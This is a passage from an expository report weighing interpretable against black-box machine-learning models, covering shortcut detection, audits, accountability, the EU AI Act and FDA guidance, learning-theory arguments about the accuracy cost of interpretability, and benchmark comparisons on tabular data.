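
Developers who can read what a model relies on can recognise a dangerous pattern and remove it before release. The best-known success is a pneumonia model that exposed such a pattern in its data. The "portable" case supports this argument less, because the researchers found that shortcut in a black box. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have revealed it, but grants that a post-hoc explanation would have too.

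Some interpretable-by-design models also use shortcuts that their explanations don't show. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, found that prototype networks used compression traces that did not appear in the networks' explanations. Transparency helps most when the shortcut is a separate, named variable. If "portable" were a column in a table, an additive model would show its contribution separately. In a concept bottleneck model without a "portable" concept, the word could still affect the label by raising another concept's score.

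### Editing a faulty part

If a model adds up separate contributions, a developer can change one without changing the others. A known fault should therefore be easier to repair than in a neural network, where one part of the computation may serve many purposes. The table shows an invented additive model that estimates the probability of a lung disease for one patient in intensive care. The developer wants to remove the effect of the portable machine, and either deletes that term or trains a new model without it.

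| Term | Original | Term deleted | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Portable X-ray | +1.2 | 0 | none |
| Intensive care | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Age | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Log-odds | 0.1 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Probability | 52% | 25% | 45% |

In the new model, most of the effect has moved to the intensive care term, because patients who have portable X-rays are often in intensive care. Deleting the portable X-ray term from the original model avoids this. But if the use of a portable machine also indicated how ill patients were, the edited model will make some of them look healthier than they are. The developer measured only the original model's accuracy, so that evidence doesn't support either the 25% or the 45% figure.

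The readable model still has an advantage here, because its developer can see where the effect went. Someone who erased the word "portable" from the images and retrained a neural network would need further tests to find out. Either developer has to test the changed model again before using it on patients.

### Audits and formal checks

An auditor can check a small model on every possible input. The sleep apnoea score described earlier has two age groups, two blood pressure groups, two sexes and three ranges of body mass index, which gives 24 combinations. Checking them all shows that a woman under 60 without high blood pressure can never screen positive. Even with a body mass index above 40, she scores 4 − 6 = −2 points, and a positive screen requires more than 1. A man of the same age and blood pressure screens positive at an index of 30. Doctors would have to decide whether that is a fault,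 but an auditor can find it in a few minutes without patient data.

Additive models allow similar checks with continuous inputs. If the age curve never falls and age appears in no pairwise term, the model cannot give an older patient a lower risk than a younger one whose other inputs are the same. The auditor can learn from one curve that this holds for all patients, including those unlike anyone in the training data.

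Such checks are also possible for some models that people can't read. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that small neural networks for preventing aircraft collisions had certain required properties, though the method needs far more computation as networks grow. In a concept bottleneck model, only the label predictor is easy to check. An auditor can show that a higher veil score always raises the estimated risk of melanoma, but not that the encoder gives high scores to images that show a veil.

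Auditors can also test a model without seeing its formula by comparing its predictions with what happened to different groups of people, but the dispute over COMPAS shows the limits of this approach. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2016 that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin objects that ProPublica's reporters had fitted their own linear model, which included race, and then treated it as an account of how COMPAS worked. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* says that later work did not validate ProPublica's findings, while Colliver, Parisini and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, still cite them as having shown bias. Publishing the formula would settle whether COMPAS uses race as an input, but auditors would still need data on outcomes to check whether the score's errors fall more heavily on one group.

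### Assigning responsibility

Rudin sees a conflict of interest in the sale of black-box models, because the company profits from each prediction while a prisoner may serve extra years due to a mistake in a score. If transparency let investigators tell whether a failure came from a wrong input, a faulty model or a human decision, they could hold the right person responsible. People who expect to answer for their mistakes are likely to take more care, so transparency should also prevent some failures.

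During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin expects that outsiders will never learn why the model gave that rating.

Transparency can also put the blame on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A supplier could argue that the doctor had the whole computation on the screen and should have noticed the fault, even if the doctor had only two minutes for the patient. Readable models help investigators find the cause of a failure, but a court can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if no one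 can explain every detail of how it works.

### Reliability without understanding

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that medicine often achieves safety without understanding how treatments work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that plausible theories have led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be harmful. He argues that correct decisions matter most to patients, and that careful testing can show whether a black box makes them. London concludes that regulators should require evidence of accuracy and reliability for a specified use, and that giving up accuracy to gain explanations could harm patients.

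Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that a doctor has good reason to believe a black box's output if developers have verified and validated the system, it is robust to small changes, it has a record of success, and experts have contributed their knowledge to it. They do not think this settles what the doctor should do. Even if the system reliably predicts that a treatment will prolong a patient's life, the patient may not want it.

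Fazelpour questions an assumption behind this debate, that a more accurate model leads to equally more accurate decisions. London makes it when he argues from the importance of correct diagnosis to the choice of the most accurate model, although Fazelpour notes that his full position is more nuanced. Babic and colleagues, as Fazelpour describes their view, make it too when they accept less accuracy as the price of fair procedures in allocating scarce resources. People stand between the model and the decision. For a yes-or-no decision, the share of wrong final decisions is

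e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that people catch, and o is the share of its correct predictions that they wrongly overturn.

Suppose a black box is wrong in 10% of cases and an interpretable model in 12%. If doctors catch 10% of the black box's errors and overturn 1% of its correct predictions, the final error rate is 9.9%. If they catch 40% of the interpretable model's errors and also overturn 1% of its correct predictions, the final error rate is 8.1%, so the less accurate model leads to better decisions. But if being able to read the model makes doctors overconfident and they overturn 4% of its correct predictions, the rate rises to 10.7%, and the black box is better. London's argument and Fazelpour's reply therefore depend on what share of a model's errors doctors catch and what share of its correct predictions they overturn, and philosophical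 argument can't determine either.

In a 2020 Twitter post, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made the case for reliability by describing a cancer patient who must choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. The choice is no easier if the alternative is a transparent machine with an 80% cure rate, because it would also cure ten fewer patients in every hundred.

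Rudin's proposed ban would not apply to either version, because the alternative to the black box is less accurate. The example also takes the cure rates as given. A real patient would need to know how the 90% cure rate was measured, on which patients, and whether the machine would work as well in their hospital.

### A trial of an opaque system

The best evidence for London's position comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, a black-box system scored each mammogram for risk, marked suspicious areas and helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read it. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other,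 without increasing false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The radiologists could not follow how the system computed its scores. Because the women were randomly assigned to groups, the result does not depend on an explanation of why the system works. It also covers the whole procedure, including the radiologists, so for this one use it answers Fazelpour's point about decisions. None of the arguments for transparency described so far has this kind of support.

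The trial shows that an opaque system can improve screening, but it did not test whether an interpretable one would have done as well. Its results are also specific to the women, scanners and software version studied. Rudin warns that a black box's accuracy can fall substantially when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. Suppose that a tenth of the clinics using the system bought a new scanner, and detection there fell to 60%. Overall detection would fall only from 80.5% to about 78.5%, still above the 73.8% of the group without AI. The overall figure would look reassuring even though women at those clinics were worse off than before.

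Clinics could find the problem by recording results separately for each scanner, but a cancer that screening missed may not come to light for a year or more. A transparent model would let them find the problem sooner if one of its readable terms depended on the scanner. In an image model, however, the dependence is more likely to be in the part that nobody can read. Clinics therefore have to monitor results after such a change, whichever kind of model they use.

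### Who needs to understand the model

The arguments for transparency apply to different people. Developers already have access to their own model, but a readable one helps them find shortcuts and edit faults, and they have months to study it. Auditors need both access and a readable model, but a company can give them the formula in confidence. Neither benefit requires doctors or patients to see the model.

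Professionals need to understand one case at a time, often quickly, so an auditor's full list of a model's properties would be of little help to an oncologist during an appointment. Colliver and colleagues argue that an oncologist who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation can only accept or reject it, which is not real supervision. They describe a concept bottleneck model that would recommend treatment for breast cancer and let the oncologist correct a tumour grade that disagreed with the pathology report. This is a design for a possible tool, and they acknowledge that clinics still make little use of concept-based models.

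Transparency is mainly useful to the person affected because it helps them contest the decision. To do that, they need to know the inputs and how they affected the decision, and they need an official with the power to change the result. Rodríguez knew only the inputs. With the formula, he could have shown how much the error mattered, but he would still have stayed in prison if the board had refused to reconsider the score.

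Publishing a formula also lets people manipulate their scores, though showing it only to auditors does not. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so someone who raises their credit score should also have become a better borrower. This reply works when people raise their scores by paying off debts, but less well for a questionnaire on which they can lie, or for fraud detection, where the people under investigation would learn what to avoid.

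Patients may care more about keeping health professionals involved than about having the AI explained. Colliver and colleagues surveyed 475 people in the UK, 85% of them current or former cancer patients. In the survey, 61% said that a clear explanation of how AI works would make it easier to accept in their care, and 84% said the same of an assurance that health professionals would remain involved. The survey measured what people would accept, which may differ from what would keep them safe.

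### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) all call for some form of understanding of AI systems, but they differ on who should have it.

| Rule | Who should understand | What they should be able to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | organisations using a high-risk system | interpret its output and use it appropriately | applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
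| AI Act, Article 14 | people who oversee the system | notice faults, resist overreliance, override the output | same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | people affected by a decision | obtain an explanation of the system's role | general start date of 2 August 2026 |
| FDA guidance on decision support | health professionals | review the basis of a recommendation themselves | final, non-binding |
| EASA concept paper | flight crew, developers, certifiers, investigators | understand how the system produces its results | non-binding guidance |

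Article 13 is the closest the AI Act comes to a requirement about the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for its users to interpret the output, but the article does not specify a type of model. The supplier must state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it, which would include a known weakness with certain scanners. The supplier must also provide information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable".

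*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists among the main demands of Article 14, on human oversight, that overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs correctly and remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much. These are abilities of people, which a supplier might support through training or a better display. The European Commission's *Article 14* page also says overseers should take account of "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could cover post-hoc explanations of a black box.

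The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using an existing black-box model for years without Article 13 applying to it.

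Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It covers harmful decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 does not explicitly require an explanation to be faithful to the model. Rudin raised the same concern about the EU's earlier data protection law, which left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete.

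It is also unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page says the right applies from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet all four criteria listed in a transcript of the guidance, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). One is that professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation. Another excludes software that analyses medical images. The sleep apnoea score could therefore qualify for the exemption, but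 a concept bottleneck model for skin lesions could not, even if it were easy to understand.

Independent review does not require a clear formula. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of how developers built and validated the algorithm. Developers could also write such a description for a neural network. An article in the National Law Review adds that the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and point out what is unknown. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not mention particular types of model.

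A clear formula does not always exempt software from the device rules. Another article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. In one example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The rules apply if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The maker of a black box that fails the criteria can still seek authorisation to sell it as a device. Colliver and colleagues report that the FDA had listed more than 1,400 AI-enabled devices by early 2026. The guidance gives companies a reason to make advice easy to review, but it does not give interpretable-by-design models priority over other ways of doing so.

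The main duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to aircraft, which fall under separate aviation law. Holistic AI's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes how the Omnibus moved machinery to a similar arrangement, with the high-risk requirements to be written into the machinery rules. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 separates the explanations that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operation from those that developers, certifiers and accident investigators need before or afterwards. Both kinds should be understandable, reliable and relevant, and people using the system should get them in time to act. The paper allows neural networks and contains no instruction to choose an interpretable-by-design model.

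Rudin has also proposed a weaker rule than a ban, under which any organisation introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The AI Act articles, the FDA's guidance and EASA's paper do not require that comparison. Without it, a hospital cannot tell from a black box's accuracy figures how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

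## Theory: when an interpretability constraint costs accuracy

A hospital without such a comparison can use learning theory to identify the conditions under which an interpretable model would lose accuracy, but not to work out how much it would lose.

### Choosing from a smaller set of models

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) leaves interpretability undefined. It assumes only that someone can judge whether each possible model is interpretable, and that this judgement does not depend on the training data. A developer who insists on interpretability then has to choose from a smaller set of models.

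Call the full set H and the interpretable part H_I. Let R(h) be a model's error rate on new cases and R̂(h) its error rate on the training cases. The best model in H is h\*, and the best in H_I is h_I\*. Nobody knows which models these are, because nobody has seen all future cases. The developer instead picks the interpretable model with the lowest training error, ĥ_I. Adding and subtracting R(h_I\*) splits its excess error into two parts:

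R(ĥ_I) − R(h\*) = [R(h_I\*) − R(h\*)] + [R(ĥ_I) − R(h_I\*)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which is how much worse the best allowed model is than the best model in H. It can't be negative, since every model in H_I is also in H. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the developer has limited data and may miss the best allowed model. A developer who searches all of H has no approximation error in this sense, but may have a larger estimation error.

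A smaller set helps with estimation because fewer models can have low training error by chance. The developer picks ĥ_I over h_I\* only if its training error is at least as low. If ĥ_I is worse on new cases, its training error must be lower than its true error, the training error of h_I\* must be higher than its true error, or both. The estimation error is therefore at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error for any model in the set. With m training cases, that gap is at most roughly proportional to √(C/m), where C is the set's capacity, a measure of how many different patterns of labels its models can fit.

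The table applies this to an invented task. The best black box has an error rate of 8% and the best interpretable model 9.5%, so the approximation error is always 1.5 percentage points. The estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients.

| Training patients | Black box (best + estimation error) | Interpretable model (best + estimation error) | Effect of the constraint |
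|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.0 + 6.0 = 14.0% | 9.5 + 1.5 = 11.0% | lowers the error |
| 4,500 | 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.0% | 9.5 + 0.5 = 10.0% | no change |
| 50,000 | 8.0 + 0.6 = 8.6% | 9.5 + 0.15 = 9.65% | raises the error |

Two researchers could therefore study the same disease with the same methods and disagree about the trade-off because one had data on a hundred times as many patients. More data eventually favours the black box in this example only because the best black-box model is more accurate than the best interpretable one. If the best interpretable model also had an error rate of 8%, the constraint would not reduce accuracy at any sample size.

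A smaller set of models does not always have a lower estimation error, because √(C/m) is only an upper limit. Dziugaite and colleagues note that when a set contains a nearly perfect model, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m, which is much faster. Ignoring constants, a black-box set with a capacity of 100 would have an estimation error of about 1% after 10,000 cases, while an interpretable set with a capacity of 25 but no nearly perfect model could have an error of 5%. Interpretability constraints are therefore most likely to reduce accuracy on tasks that a complex model can solve almost perfectly.

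### Many good models

The approximation error is small if H_I contains a model almost as good as the best in H. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that this is likely when many models do almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set is

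{ h in H : R̂(h) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + θ }

where ĥ is the model in H with the lowest training error and θ is the margin the developer will accept. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. In Fazelpour's formulation, a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises only when this set contains no interpretable model.

The simplest version of the argument treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models and 1% of them are nearly as good as the best. Semenova and colleagues calculate that 526 simple models are then enough to give at least a 99% chance that one of them is nearly as good as the best complex model. If only 0.1% of the complex models are that good, 5,156 simple models are needed.

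Real proportions are far smaller. The researchers estimated them for 38 tabular datasets, using decision trees seven levels deep and a generous margin of five percentage points. Even the proportions they call large were about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent. At 10⁻³⁷ per cent, a developer would need more than 10³⁹ random draws to be 99% sure of finding one good tree. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are only about 2 × 10¹¹ full trees three levels deep, so if these simple trees were a random sample, they would almost certainly all miss the Rashomon set.

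Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the random sample is artificial and also prove a version without it. This version assumes that the measure of error is smooth, so that changing a model's outputs by a small amount δ changes its error by at most Kδ, for some constant K. It also assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ of it. The simple neighbour of the best complex model then has an error at most Kδ higher, so it belongs to the Rashomon set if Kδ is no larger than θ. A larger Rashomon set can hold more such neighbours, so it contains more simple models.

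The theorem depends most on the assumption about neighbours, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The researchers concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. The smoothness condition also excludes the plain error rate, since a tiny change in a score can flip a prediction from "no disease" to "disease". The theorem explains how a simple, accurate model could exist, but a developer usually can't use it to prove that one does.

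On every dataset where the estimated proportion was large, five standard methods, from logistic regression to large collections of trees, had similar accuracy. A developer can easily run the same comparison, and similar accuracy is some reason to look for a simple model. It is only a hint, because the methods sometimes also performed alike when the estimated proportion was small.

### Noisy outcomes

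Many of the outcomes that hospitals and courts want to predict depend partly on chance. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again may depend on whether he finds a job, which no record from before his release can show. Such noise narrows the differences between models. If chance flips each outcome with probability ρ, a model with error rate e on the original outcomes has an error rate of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

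on the flipped ones. Two models with error rates of 5% and 9% differ by four points. With ρ = 0.25, their error rates become 27.5% and 29.5%, a difference of two points. With a margin of three points, the worse model was outside the Rashomon set before and is inside it now.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noise also leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's performance on the training data a worse guide to its performance on new cases. An analyst who tests models on held-back data notices this and switches to a simpler type, such as a shallower tree. Across 19 datasets, simpler model types had a larger share of models that performed nearly as well as the best of their type. In another experiment, the researchers flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of nearly optimal trees rose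 on average.

The evidence for the link is mostly experimental, as they acknowledge. Their direct proof covers one kind of linear regression, with noise in the inputs instead of the outcomes. A large share of good models within a simple type also doesn't show that the type is accurate, because "good" here means close to the best model of that type, which could itself be much worse than a black box. The argument holds only if the analyst's test on held-back data shows that the simpler type predicts at least as well.

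Semenova and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to assume black boxes are likely to be more accurate in medicine, criminal justice and lending. Their results make that conclusion plausible for noisy predictions, such as who will be arrested within two years. They support it much less for a diagnosis that a good test can confirm, even though both are high-stakes.

### Pixels, sound and text

The argument for simple models is weaker when the inputs are raw pixels, partly because it assumes that simple models can closely approximate good complex ones. A decision tree approximates a smooth function by flat pieces, one for each leaf. In a standard result that Semenova and colleagues list, the guaranteed error with N pieces and d inputs shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many pieces. That is 8 times as many for three inputs, about a million times for 20, and 2^10,000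 times for a grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels.

Tabular problems often avoid this growth because a few of the 20 variables carry most of the information. Photographs rarely avoid it, because moving a camera slightly changes almost every pixel but leaves the bird in the picture the same. A short rule about particular pixels will therefore usually fail on the next photograph. The researchers warn that the seven-level trees they used to estimate the Rashomon set may not suit images.

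Even an accurate small model of pixels would be hard to interpret, because a single pixel means little on its own, as does a single air-pressure reading in a sound recording. A word in a medical note has a meaning of its own, but context can reverse what it implies about the patient, as in "no sign of pneumonia". For these inputs, a short formula is not necessarily readable, and the Rashomon argument concerns only whether the formula is short.

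Concept bottleneck models change the constraint by requiring predictions to come from a short formula over named concepts instead of pixels. Their approximation error then depends on the list of concepts and can be large if the list is incomplete.

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024), Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study whether a small decision tree built from simple conditions can approximate a complex classifier. They prove that, given even a weak advance guarantee on the depth needed, some fixed depth is enough for every data distribution and every level of accuracy. A tree of that depth could still be far too large for a person to read.

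### The cost of the search

So far we have assumed that the developer always finds the model with the lowest training error. In practice the search may miss it, and the resulting optimisation error becomes part of any measured accuracy gap.

*Proper decision trees* (2025) cites Hyafil and Rivest's 1976 proof that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete, which means that no known method is always fast as the problem grows. Semenova and colleagues add that finding the best rule list or linear model with whole-number coefficients can be similarly hard, which affects scoring systems.

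Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which an interpretability constraint makes an easy learning problem hard. Suppose a perfect rule for identifying high-risk patients has the form "A or B or C", where each letter is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "over 70 and diabetic". Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can always find an accurate rule in this form. But every such rule can be rewritten as a long list of three-way "or" statements that must all be true, such as "over 70 or smoker or short of breath", and a fast method can learn this list. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the method has to consider up to 40³ = 64,000 statements, and the result may be too long to read.

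The interpretability constraint adds no approximation error here, because the short rule is perfect, and learning it takes less data than learning the long one. A developer with an ordinary computer could still fail to find the perfect rule, end up with a less accurate short one, and wrongly blame interpretability for the lost accuracy.

The older tree methods described earlier avoid the hard search by greedily choosing whichever split looks best at each step. This can produce very inaccurate trees. Suppose patients do well on both of two drugs or on neither, but badly on exactly one, and all four combinations are equally common. Knowing whether a patient takes one of the drugs does not improve the prediction, so a greedy method has no basis for splitting on either, even though a tree that splits on both would always be right.

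On real data the loss is usually smaller. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which greedy trees were on average one to two percentage points less accurate than optimal ones, and up to ten points less accurate on some datasets. Solvers that guarantee an optimal tree rule out whole groups of trees that can't beat the best one found so far. They can handle tens of inputs and shallow trees, but the number of subproblems grows quickly, reaching about 3 × 10¹¹ in the worst case with 100 inputs and five levels.

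Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy splits hurt performance most near the top of the tree. Their method, SPLIT, searches thoroughly over the first few levels while assuming greedy splits below them, then replaces the greedy branches with optimal ones. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for an optimal solver, and performed almost as well. A related method, which approximates the whole Rashomon set of trees, reduced the time for one calculation on the same data from four hours to just over three minutes.

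These solvers make it much harder to justify comparing a black box with a greedy tree. Approximation error remains, because even the best small tree may be less accurate than a neural network. SPLIT works only for trees, and developers must convert continuous inputs such as blood pressure into yes-or-no conditions, which can also reduce accuracy.

### The price of interpretability

Interpretability comes in degrees, so a developer may want to know how much accuracy each further simplification costs. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, answer this by treating a model as something that a reader builds up in small steps. In a linear model, a step changes one coefficient. In a tree, it splits one leaf. They score a sequence of models m₁, m₂, … by adding up the errors c along the way:

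interpretability loss = γ c(m₁) + γ² c(m₂) + γ³ c(m₃) + …

A model's loss is that of the best sequence of steps leading to it, and a lower loss means a more interpretable model. When γ is very large, the loss depends mostly on the number of steps, as in the usual preference for small models. When γ is close to zero, it depends mostly on how well the first steps predict.

In their example, a linear model predicts a child's age from height and weight. The most accurate model multiplies height by 2.12 and weight by −0.94, on standardised scales, and has a mean squared error of 0.25. If the height term is introduced first, the intermediate model has an error of 1.13. Starting with the weight term gives an error of 4.74, which is worse than the 2.04 from having no model, because the term on its own implies that heavier children are younger. A greedy sequence has errors of 0.42 and then 0.39. With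 γ = 1, the sequence that starts with height has a loss of 1.13 + 0.25 = 1.38, and the greedy one has a loss of 0.42 + 0.39 = 0.81. By this measure the greedy model is easier to understand, but its final error is 0.14 higher.

The researchers then plot the lowest achievable error at each level of interpretability, and call this trade-off the price of interpretability. To predict average test scores in Californian schools, they started with a one-variable model that had an error of 0.122. Four steps reduced the error to 0.097, close to the 0.095 of the best linear model using all the variables. This comparison covers only linear models, and a black box might have had a lower error than any of them.

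The accuracy lost to interpretability also depends on the choice of steps and of γ, which are judgements about readers that can't be checked mathematically. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) compares the interpretability of different types of model by the smallest number of parameters each needs to make a prediction. This number includes all the nodes in a tree or all the connections in a neural network. The paper puts the loss at about 4.2 percentage points of accuracy for trees that also had to meet a fairness requirement. However, its measure gives a model with 20 named medical variables the same score as one with 20 pixels.

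### The size of the gap

A developer can't calculate the approximation error in advance, because it depends on the best models in both sets and on all future cases. Theoretical limits on the estimation error are usually too loose to help. For the 2 × 10¹¹ three-level trees mentioned earlier and 5,000 patients, a standard bound of the kind that Semenova and colleagues use guarantees with 95% confidence that every tree's training error is within 5.4 percentage points of its true error. The estimation error could then be as high as 10.9 points, so the bound is too loose to show whether an interpretable model loses two points.

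The theory also holds the data fixed, so it leaves out the benefit Rudin reported from New York, where reading the models led the team to correct the data. Better data could lower the error of both kinds of model, or help one more than the other. To measure the accuracy gap on a particular task, researchers have to train both kinds of model as well as they can and test them on the same new cases.

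## Accuracy tests on tabular data

The best-known early comparison of interpretable models and black boxes was a contest held in 2018 by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Entrants received data on about 10,000 people with credit secured on their homes and had to predict who would fall behind on repayments. FICO wanted black boxes with explanations added, but Rudin's team entered an interpretable model that scored groups of related inputs and then combined the scores. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with about 73% for the best black box.

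That 0.8-percentage-point difference amounts to 80 fewer mistakes per 10,000 applicants, but it could easily be chance. If two models disagree about a tenth of 2,000 test applicants, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The contest therefore shows that an interpretable model could match black boxes on this dataset, but not that it was better. Repayment is also a noisy outcome, which tends to narrow the gap between models.

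*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) reported a similar result using loans from the American platform Lending Club. The benchmark was XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. An EBM and another interpretable model performed comparably with 10 inputs, 88.5% fewer than the benchmark used. However, the researchers needed the black box to build these models, because they chose the 10 inputs by applying SHAP, a post-hoc method, to it. A lender would not need a black box to use the finished models.

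### Comparisons across many datasets

Rudin and colleagues argue that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) tested seven generalised additive models against seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty datasets. They searched over the settings of every model, which took 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

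This contradicts DARPA's chart, but black boxes could still be a little more accurate on average, or much more accurate on a few tasks. If additive models tied on 18 of 20 datasets and were ten points less accurate on the other two, the average gap would be only one point. A hospital with one of those two tasks would learn little from the average.

Additive models do worst when an outcome depends on a combination of several inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this loss as a trade-off for their interpretability, but adds that they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Suppose patients do badly exactly when they take an odd number of three drugs, and all eight combinations are equally common. No single drug or pair of drugs predicts the outcome, so every curve and heat map in an EBM would be flat, and its AUC would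 be 0.5. A neural network could learn the pattern, but so could a three-level decision tree, which people can read. A poor result for one type of interpretable model therefore doesn't rule out the others.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 137 for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for classification (predicting yes or no). EBMs ranked first on regression, but their scores were not significantly different from those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. On classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did poorly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank.

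Each method had its own weaknesses:

| Method | Where it did relatively badly |
|---|---|
| Linear models | outcomes that don't follow a straight line |
| Decision trees | strongly linear outcomes, and outcomes outside the training range |
| EBMs | regression data with many inputs or few cases per input |
| Symbolic regression | large datasets |
| Nearest neighbours (copying the most similar past cases) | sparse or noisy data |
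| Optimal sparse trees | sensitive to how rare one of the two outcomes was |

Symbolic regression probably did relatively worse on large datasets because its selection rule kept the formulas very short. The optimal trees were much smaller than ordinary trees, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train. Their lower accuracy seems to conflict with the comparisons that Babbar and colleagues cite, in which greedy trees were less accurate. But Billa and colleagues allowed ordinary trees up to six levels, whereas the optimal method is designed to give up some accuracy for a smaller tree.

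The researchers also tested the methods on data that differed from the training data. For regression, they left out a quarter of the range of outcomes during training and tested on that quarter. For classification, they changed the share of "yes" cases by up to a factor of two. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN, an additive model that learns its curves with neural networks, remained the best on regression. Linear models with added squares and products of the inputs fell in the ranking, as did decision trees. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a leaf, so it can't predict a value outside the range it was trained on. These tests give only a rough idea of what would happen in a hospital, because they alter the outcomes directly, whereas a new blood test or questionnaire would alter the inputs.

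Billa and colleagues included no black boxes, so their results can't be used to measure the accuracy gap between black boxes and interpretable models. But the results do show which interpretable models a fair comparison should include. A researcher who compared XGBoost with only a linear model would often overstate the gap, especially in regression.

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, found a trade-off between the two when predicting daily bicycle traffic in four cities from data such as the weather and public holidays. They ranked the models by interpretability, using an existing scale to order the model types and the number of parameters to order models of the same type. Among the interpretable models, the ones that were easier to interpret predicted significantly worse. They found no such relationship among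 the black boxes.

This result agrees with Rudin and colleagues, who concede that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. The correlation covers only interpretable models, so it doesn't show that the best of them was worse than the best black box. The ranking also depends on a subjective order of model types, and Obster and colleagues warn against applying the result to other data.

### Heart attacks in a national survey

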